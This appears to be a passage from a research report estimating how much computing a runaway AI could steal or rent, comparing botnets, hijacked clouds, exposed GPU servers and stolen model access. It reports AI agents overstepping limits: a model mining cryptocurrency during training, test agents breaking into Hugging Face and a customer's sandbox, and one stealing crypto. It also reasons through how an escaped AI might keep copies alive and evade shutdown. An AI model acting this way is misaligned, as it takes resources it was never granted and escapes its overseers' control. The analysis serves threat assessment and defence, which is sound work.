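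Nobody appears to have published a count of internet-reachable servers with suitable GPUs. The nearest figures are for servers running Ollama or Ray. Sysdig cites independent researchers who found roughly 175,000 Ollama servers open to the public in more than 130 countries, and Oligo counted 230,000 reachable Ray servers in 2025. Both counts include machines without accelerators, and they may overlap.

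The number of useful servers could be far smaller. Suppose one in 20 of the Ollama servers has an 80-gigabyte accelerator, and an agent could take control of one in ten of those. That leaves 875 servers, or about 270 H100-equivalents if each has one A100. Both shares are guesses. If each could be too high or too low by a factor of three, the number of servers is between about 100 and 8,000.

The pool of usable machines also depends on which model is spreading. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, Qwen3.6-27B would fit on some gaming cards, which would add many machines. But Air and colleagues tested it on an A100, and the compressed version might succeed less often. Servers that can hold a frontier-scale model are much rarer, and their owners have more reason to protect them.

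### Mining during training

The clearest case of an agent diverting computing without instructions comes from an Alibaba-affiliated project. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how the team used reinforcement learning to train ROME, a model that writes and runs code to complete tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens behavior that earned a reward. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, including patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining.

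The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team then compared the times with its own records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs contained the commands the agent had issued. It had used some of the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, although its task instructions did not include mining and the tasks did not require it.

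This was cryptojacking, but the agent diverted GPUs it could already reach, which the project had assigned to training, rather than taking hardware from an outsider. The researchers don't state how many GPUs it used, for how long or how much it mined, so the case doesn't help estimate capacity.

The agent's purpose is also uncertain. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training, which suggests that mining somehow served the agent's task. The logs are good evidence that the agent started the mining, but much weaker evidence of why. The account does not show that the agent tried to spend the coins or had a use for them. A model trained on a great deal of public code would have seen mining software many times, and it may have run some while trying commands at random.

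### Outside machines in the 2026 laboratory incidents

In July 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI got onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. OpenAI says the agents were trying to solve their test tasks and were looking for files on Hugging Face that might help. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

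According to Hugging Face's account, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the agents gained full control of a sandbox, a closed environment for running code, that belonged to another company's customer. They ran the whole campaign from there. The programmer Simon Willison identifies the sandbox's host as Modal, which rents out computing for AI work. OpenAI also reported limited use of four accounts on outside services, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

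Dubach dates the first recovered command run with full control of the sandbox to 9 July. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access to its own systems on 13 July, so the agents probably used the sandbox for about four days. OpenAI, the agents' developer, did not notice suspicious activity in its own network until six days later, on 19 July, and connected it with the break-in the next day.

At Hugging Face itself, the agents ran code on 41 machines that process datasets. OpenAI gives no specifications for these machines, but if each had eight ordinary processor cores, together they would provide about 0.03 H100-equivalents. The agents also gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines that might have offered far more computing power, but we can't infer from their access how much of the cluster they used.

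In a smaller case in May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI training run found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had exposed online. One agent used a token to set up a small web application on Hugging Face's servers under somebody else's account. The application needed hardly any processing power, but nobody had told the agent to obtain outside hosting.

In all these cases the agents used outside machines to run commands and relay traffic, while their models ran in OpenAI's own data centres, so OpenAI could still have stopped them by shutting down the models. In Palisade's experiment, by contrast, the copy no longer depended on the original server. The incidents weaken the assumption that an AI would steal computing only to preserve itself, since these agents did it to get through a test.

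Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also escaped a test environment in 2026. Air and colleagues cite the escape as evidence that a frontier model can find and exploit real flaws, but say that the model did not transfer its weights or replicate itself.

An agent might also steal money and use it to rent computing. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* reports that an OpenAI agent took cryptocurrency during a test to pay transaction fees. The agent was trying to complete its task, not buy computing, but an agent that can get money this way has less need to hijack machines.

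### Agents that people built to run on stolen models

Criminals have begun to build agents that depend on hijacked models. In summer 2026 the security company Symantec captured the instructions for one such agent when its operators sent them to a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes how the hijacked model plans an attack, looks for new targets, collects credentials and installs mining software. The instructions allow up to 100,000 steps without human approval, which would take more than 11 days at ten seconds a step.

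People wrote the agent's instructions and chose its goal, although *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls it rogue. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) more accurately describes an agent designed to carry out a full attack without human intervention. Symantec's decoy didn't execute the agent's commands, so the case doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed. The 127,000 requests that the decoy logged don't measure the agent's reach, because most came from outsiders who were scanning for AI services or testing stolen keys.

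Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* documents an attack on a real French online shop. The attacker ran Strix, an AI agent for security testing, on hijacked AI infrastructure and instructed it to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in publicising such cases, but its sensors recorded the instructions directly.

As with other LLMjacking, a new instance of such an agent needs no weights or GPU of its own, so the time per attempt could fall well below an hour. There are also more targets, because any exposed model that can follow the instructions is enough, and credentials from one victim may give access to paid accounts with stronger models.

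The most such agents could do is still hard to estimate, because many of the 175,000 open Ollama servers may run models too weak to plan an attack. Symantec's agent seems to have aimed to make only modest use of the hardware it infected, since the mining script that reached the decoy a day after the instructions was apparently meant for servers that manage cameras.

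## Stolen computing compared with bought computing

Anyone with money can rent accelerators by the hour, so for someone who wants the computing itself, each kind of theft is worth what it would cost to rent the same computing.

### The price of renting

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for the middle of October 2026. An index of actual rentals at specialised cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour for one H100. The median advertised price, from 36 listings by 34 providers, was $3.53. At the lower price, 100 H100s cost

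*100 × 24 hours × $2.74 = $6,576 a day,*

and at the advertised price they cost $8,472. Buyers used to pay less. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts one-year rentals of H100s at about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 through 2024. At $2 to $3 an hour, the same 100 chips cost $4,800 to $7,200 a day.

GPU rents rose in 2026, though reports disagree on how much. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* says H100 rents had risen 35% since January, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54%, and both cite the same data company. H100 rents rose again in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which puts Nvidia's newer B200 at $9.52 an hour. Epoch AI counts the closely related GB200 as 2.53 H100-equivalents. If the B200 is about as fast, it costs roughly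 $3.76 an hour per H100-equivalent, so newer chips don't make arithmetic cheaper to rent.

Victims of cloud theft pay much more than this. The server with eight A100s that an intruder started in November 2025 cost $32.77 an hour, or about $13 an hour per H100-equivalent. Specialised providers rented H100s for roughly a quarter to a fifth of that price in October 2026. A victim's bill is therefore higher than what the thief would have had to spend to buy the same computing.

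### The routes side by side

A test by a call-centre consultancy gives a rough way to convert stolen access to a hosted model into a number of GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* reports that the firm rented a server with four H200s to run the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for its coding agents. The server generated at most about 213 tokens a second. The thief who ran up nearly $1 million in model charges in under eight hours had an estimated 350 to 1,700 answers in progress at once. At 50 tokens a second each, those answers would require 80 to 400 such servers, or about 330 to 1,600 H200s. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100.

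This conversion could be wrong in either direction. A large provider gets more output from each chip than one firm's test server does, but the thief's customers probably used a bigger model than DeepSeek's.

The table prices every H100-equivalent at $2.74 to $3.53 an hour, as if it were as useful as a real H100.

| Route | Machines held at one time | H100-equivalents on paper | What they could run | Usual duration | Rent for as many H100s, per day |
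|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet of TV boxes | 450,000 to 2 million | 22 to 96 | A very weak model on each box | Months | $1,400 to $8,100 |
| Botnet of PCs | 1 million | 900 to 17,000 | Small models on the better graphics cards, or a frontier-scale model at a token every few seconds | Years | $59,000 to $1.4 million |
| Mining botnet, judged by its income | The equivalent of 122 to 30,000 processors | 0.5 to 10 | Small models, or a large one on a server with enough memory | Months to years | $30 to $850 |
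| Cloud accounts, hijacked or opened by fraud | 1 to 12 servers with eight A100s | 2.5 to 30 | A compressed frontier-scale model | Minutes to months | $160 to $2,500 |
| Exposed GPU servers, an estimate of what is within reach | 100 to 8,000 | 30 to 2,500 | A 27-billion-parameter model on each | Unknown | $2,000 to $210,000 |
| Hosted models, one victim | None | 330 to 1,600, judged by output | The strongest models on sale | Hours | $22,000 to $136,000 |

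The PC botnet looks the most valuable, but its estimated value is the least reliable because it depends on the unmeasured share of infected PCs with good graphics cards. The more plausible output, 100 H100-equivalents, would rent for $6,600 to $8,500 a day.

The estimate for TV boxes depends most on how many are online at the same moment. The mining figures depend on how much of a thief's income researchers can see. The estimate for a cloud account depends almost entirely on whether its quota covers accelerators. The figure for exposed servers rests on guesses about what share have a suitable accelerator and what share an intruder could take over. For hosted models, the least certain number is the length of each answer.

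Stolen model access is the only route criminals have used that has plausibly delivered hundreds of H100s' worth of work from a frontier model, and it did so for less than a working day. Renting 330 to 1,600 H100s for eight hours would cost about $7,000 to $45,000, a small fraction of the victim's bill. Most of that bill paid for the model's quality and the provider's margin. An actor content with an open-weight model could have avoided those costs.

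### How much of the world's supply this is

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates worldwide sales of AI accelerators at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably in operation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at that date, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, while Google DeepMind was using about 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million.

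| Stolen computing | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's fleet | Share of 16 million worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles O. Parks III's cloud fraud | 30 | 0.002% | 0.0002% |
| A million PCs, plausible output | 100 | 0.006% | 0.0006% |
| Hosted models, top of the range | 1,600 | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| A million PCs, highest figure on paper | 17,000 | 1% | 0.1% |

OpenAI's fleet can do in one day what would take 100 H100s 48 years. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's figures is small compared with this gap. The ranges in *AI Chip Sales*, its database behind the world total, mostly span a factor of about two.

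The gap is also growing. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so a thief with a constant number of machines would have had about a sixteenth as much computing power relative to OpenAI after those two years. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports a newer Epoch AI estimate that, between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the peak arithmetic performance of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold, while their capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold.

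Epoch AI measures that capacity with an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when each agent has a stored history of 262,000 tokens. On this index, one Nvidia GB300 equals eight H200s, though in a check with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered only about half of what the index predicted. Home hardware would do very badly on this index. With the typical model dimensions used for the eight-H100 server, a history of that length fills about 65 gigabytes, twice the memory of an RTX 5090. The shares in the table therefore overstate the capacity of stolen computing, at least for agents that work on long tasks.

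### Starting with nothing

A shortage of money is most serious just after an AI escapes. It can't rent a machine for even an hour, so it can't do the work that would earn the money to keep renting. If it can break into a server, it can run its first copy for free.

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argues that people give too little attention to AIs that copy themselves and adapt outside anyone's control. In the simplest version of the argument, a GPU costs $1 an hour, and an AI that can reliably earn more than that can pay for a growing number of copies. But at October 2026 prices, a frontier-scale model that needs eight H100s has to earn $22 to $28 an hour to cover its rent.

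Honest work might not earn that much. The call-centre consultancy's four H200s cost $441 a day at the standard rate, while DeepSeek charged $184 to $223 for the same work through its own service. An AI that rented that server and sold its answers at DeepSeek's price would lose about half of what it spent. It would need to sell something scarcer than plain model output, and companies running legitimate agents would compete for the same customers and push prices down.

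An AI that steals computing does not have to earn rent, but it has to keep finding machines. A copy on a stolen server must produce at least one successor, on average, before the owner removes it. This may be easier than earning $22 an hour if the AI is good at hacking and has no legal identity. Stolen computing is also less stable, because a paying customer can normally keep a machine for as long as the money lasts.

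A short theft of computing may produce no useful output. The consultancy needed five attempts to get DeepSeek's model running stably, and the model took 10 to 15 minutes to load each time. A thief with the same trouble would spend about an hour before getting useful output, and some thefts of accelerators end sooner. An AI that had practised the installation would waste less time, but it would still have to move and load the weights.

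Stolen access to a hosted model avoids this delay, which is the best argument that money hardly matters at the start. But the provider can revoke the key, and an AI that its developer has never released would have to hand its work to a different model.

### Turning theft into rent

An actor can also steal something it can sell, then use the proceeds to rent computing in the ordinary way. The incomes below come from the cases in earlier sections, and the last column shows each income divided by the October 2026 price of an H100.

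| Source of income | Income per day | H100s it would rent |
|---|---|---|
| Monero mining, the botnet that Akamai stopped | $71 | About 1 |
| Resold model access, the victim with the bill of nearly $1 million | $1,000 to $2,000 | 12 to 30 |
| Bandwidth of Kimwolf's 1.8 million TV boxes, as XLab calculated it | $2,900 | 35 to 45 |
| Monero mining, Smominru in early 2018 | $8,500 | 100 to 130 |

A botnet whose hardware is poorly suited to running large AI models can still earn enough to rent servers that can run them. Kimwolf's boxes together provided perhaps 5 or 6 H100-equivalents of usable computing, but the income from their internet connections would rent four or five eight-H100 servers, each able to run a trillion-parameter model. Smominru's processors did the work of only about ten H100s but earned enough for over a hundred, although its income came from a boom in cryptocurrency prices.

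Resold model access converts into rented compute much less efficiently. At Jet Night's price of $60 a month, or $2 a day, an operator would need 3,300 to 4,200 subscribers to rent 100 H100s. If each subscriber made 500 to 1,000 calls a day at $2 a call, victims would owe between $3 million and $8 million every day. Lighter users would cost the victims less, but charges anywhere close to that would alert every provider. Someone who has stolen access to a frontier model and needs its answers would do far better to use it directly than to resell it.

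The criminal income from all these schemes is still hard to spend. It may be quite practical to stop an AI from renting large machines with the money, even if it is nearly impossible to stop it from committing fraud.

Parks's fraud against two cloud providers suggests that a person, at least, can get past the controls on renting computers. An AI could pay people to rent machines or buy graphics cards on its behalf, though any of them could report or cheat it. A hundred H100s cost $2.4 million to $3.1 million a year, an ordinary budget for a start-up. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, so a customer spending a few million would not stand out by its size alone.

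Even legitimate buyers may find no machines to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a rush for GPUs in spring 2026, as demand for coding models and open-weight models surged. A buyer can offer more money or sign a longer contract, but a thief using a hijacked account can only keep trying. One intruder failed five times to start a machine with eight H100s.

### Running a very large model

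The choice between stealing and buying computing matters more as the model gets bigger. Suppose an escaped model has ten trillion parameters, near the top of the plausible range for closed models. At 4 bits each, its weights take up 5 terabytes, which barely fits on eight servers with eight H100s each. The model might need twelve servers to leave room for working memory.

One copy would then occupy 64 to 96 H100s, which an actor with money could afford to rent for about $4,200 to $8,100 a day. A thief would have to hold eight to twelve servers of the most closely watched kind at the same time. The best-documented theft of such a machine involved one server with older chips and lasted five minutes.

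The servers don't need a specialised network. If the model passes 32 kilobytes per token from one server to the next, an ordinary data-centre link of one gigabyte a second can carry about 30,000 tokens a second. The servers could even be in different data centres, but the delay between them would limit the speed of each conversation. At 20 milliseconds per hop, a token would take about a quarter of a second to pass through twelve servers, not counting computation, so each conversation could produce at most four tokens a second.

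Keeping such a chain alive on stolen machines looks difficult but conceivable. If each server lasted a day on average, the chain of twelve would lose one every two hours. A replacement would have to download about 420 gigabytes, which takes under six minutes at 10 gigabits a second. The thief would need twelve new GPU servers every day, each with eight large accelerators. No recorded case comes close to that rate, but an AI that could reliably find and break into such servers would face no further technical obstacle.

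Smaller models are easier to run on stolen hardware. Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single A100, which a thief can find more easily and replace without disturbing any other copy. Money therefore matters most to a very large AI and hardly at all to one that fits on a single GPU.

### Staying small or drawing a response

As a thief takes more machines, more owners have a reason to act, and they are more likely to act together. The authorities took months to seize the control servers of Kimwolf, a botnet that sold bandwidth, but a runaway AI would probably provoke a faster and broader effort. Cloud providers could search every account they host for its software, traffic and patterns of activity.

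An AI could split into separate groups that use different methods and don't know one another's locations, so that discovering one group would reveal little about the rest. Criminal networks and insurgencies have often survived heavy pressure this way. But larger, more capable models need more hardware per copy, which limits how many groups the AI can form. A hundred H100s can support a hundred independent copies of a 27-billion-parameter model, twelve copies of a trillion-parameter model, or one copy of a ten-trillion-parameter model.

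Whether this counts as failure depends on what the AI needs. Roughly human-level AIs might be very hard to shut down completely even if they never held a noticeable share of the world's GPUs, because a few surviving copies are enough to start again. That claim is compatible with everything in the table, but it doesn't imply that those copies could rival a large company or cause a catastrophe.

Competing with the leading laboratories would take far more. Five percent of 16 million H100-equivalents is 800,000, somewhat less than half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Renting that many H100s would cost $53 million to $68 million a day. A thief would need to control 100,000 servers with eight H100s each, and if access to each server lasted a month, would have to capture about 3,300 servers a day.

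Concentrated ownership makes such a theft even harder. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies have large security teams and can shut down machines centrally. A thief who avoided them entirely would have to take about a sixth of the remaining computing to reach 5% of the world total. A thief who got into the central controls of one of the five could in principle reach 5% at once, but thousands of paying customers would notice within minutes that they had lost the use of their machines.

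Without such a share, a runaway AI would also struggle to improve itself as fast as the laboratories improve their models. It might steal their newer weights instead of training its own, but it would then need hardware large enough to run them. If the laboratories deliberately slowed down for a long time, the AI would fall behind less quickly, because its small fleet could keep working. Governments able to enforce such a slowdown could probably also restrict who rents accelerators, but they would have to find the stolen ones separately.

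Bought computing also has the weakness of depending on somebody else's machines. The consultancy also rented its server at a "spot" rate of $9.19 an hour, half the standard price, on terms that let the provider take the machine back. The provider did so within minutes of the last test. A provider that discovered it was renting to a runaway AI would cut it off just as quickly. Until then, paying would give the AI time and a choice of hardware.

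### What criminals cannot show

Nearly all the evidence on stolen computing comes from thefts committed for profit. The thieves stopped taking machines when more would not have been profitable, and they used each machine for whatever earned the most. Criminals who need a few H100s can rent them, so they have little reason to hold stolen ones for months. The small accelerator thefts on record therefore don't show the most that anyone could take.

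They still have some value as evidence, because accelerators are valuable to criminals too. Someone renting out 1,000 stolen H100s at half price would take in $33,000 to $42,000 a day, four or five times what Smominru earned at its best. Criminals already sell stolen model access at similar discounts, and intruders do request H100s when they get into a cloud account. If large numbers of accelerators were easy to take and keep, a market in them would probably have appeared by now, especially since rents rose by a third or more in 2026, which would have made such a market more attractive.

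An AI could do more skilled work than these criminals can. A gang has a handful of capable people, while an AI with a few hundred running copies could study hundreds of targets at once. Ten times as many successful break-ins a day would mean ten times as many machines held, as long as owners reacted no faster and vulnerable servers didn't run out. Claude's success rate in Palisade's tests rose more than tenfold in nine months, so a forecast based on human intruders could become outdated quickly. The break-in attempts would also leave traces, so making ten times as many would give defenders ten times as many chances to notice.

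Defenders will have the same kind of AI and can use it to find flaws in their own software, read logs that nobody has time to read, and flag a sudden request for GPUs in an unfamiliar region. The benefit will probably be uneven, because a company with a million accelerators can protect all of them with one system, while the owner of a forgotten server or a cheap TV box may never install an update. Better AI on both sides could therefore make neglected hardware easier to steal and large accelerator fleets harder, leaving thieves with even more machines that are poor substitutes for purchased accelerators.

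Widely used AI software is the most likely exception. An AI that first found a security hole like the one exploited in the ShadowRay campaigns could take over many good machines in a few hours and run something much harder to notice than a cryptocurrency miner. No past campaign shows how long the owners would take to notice it.
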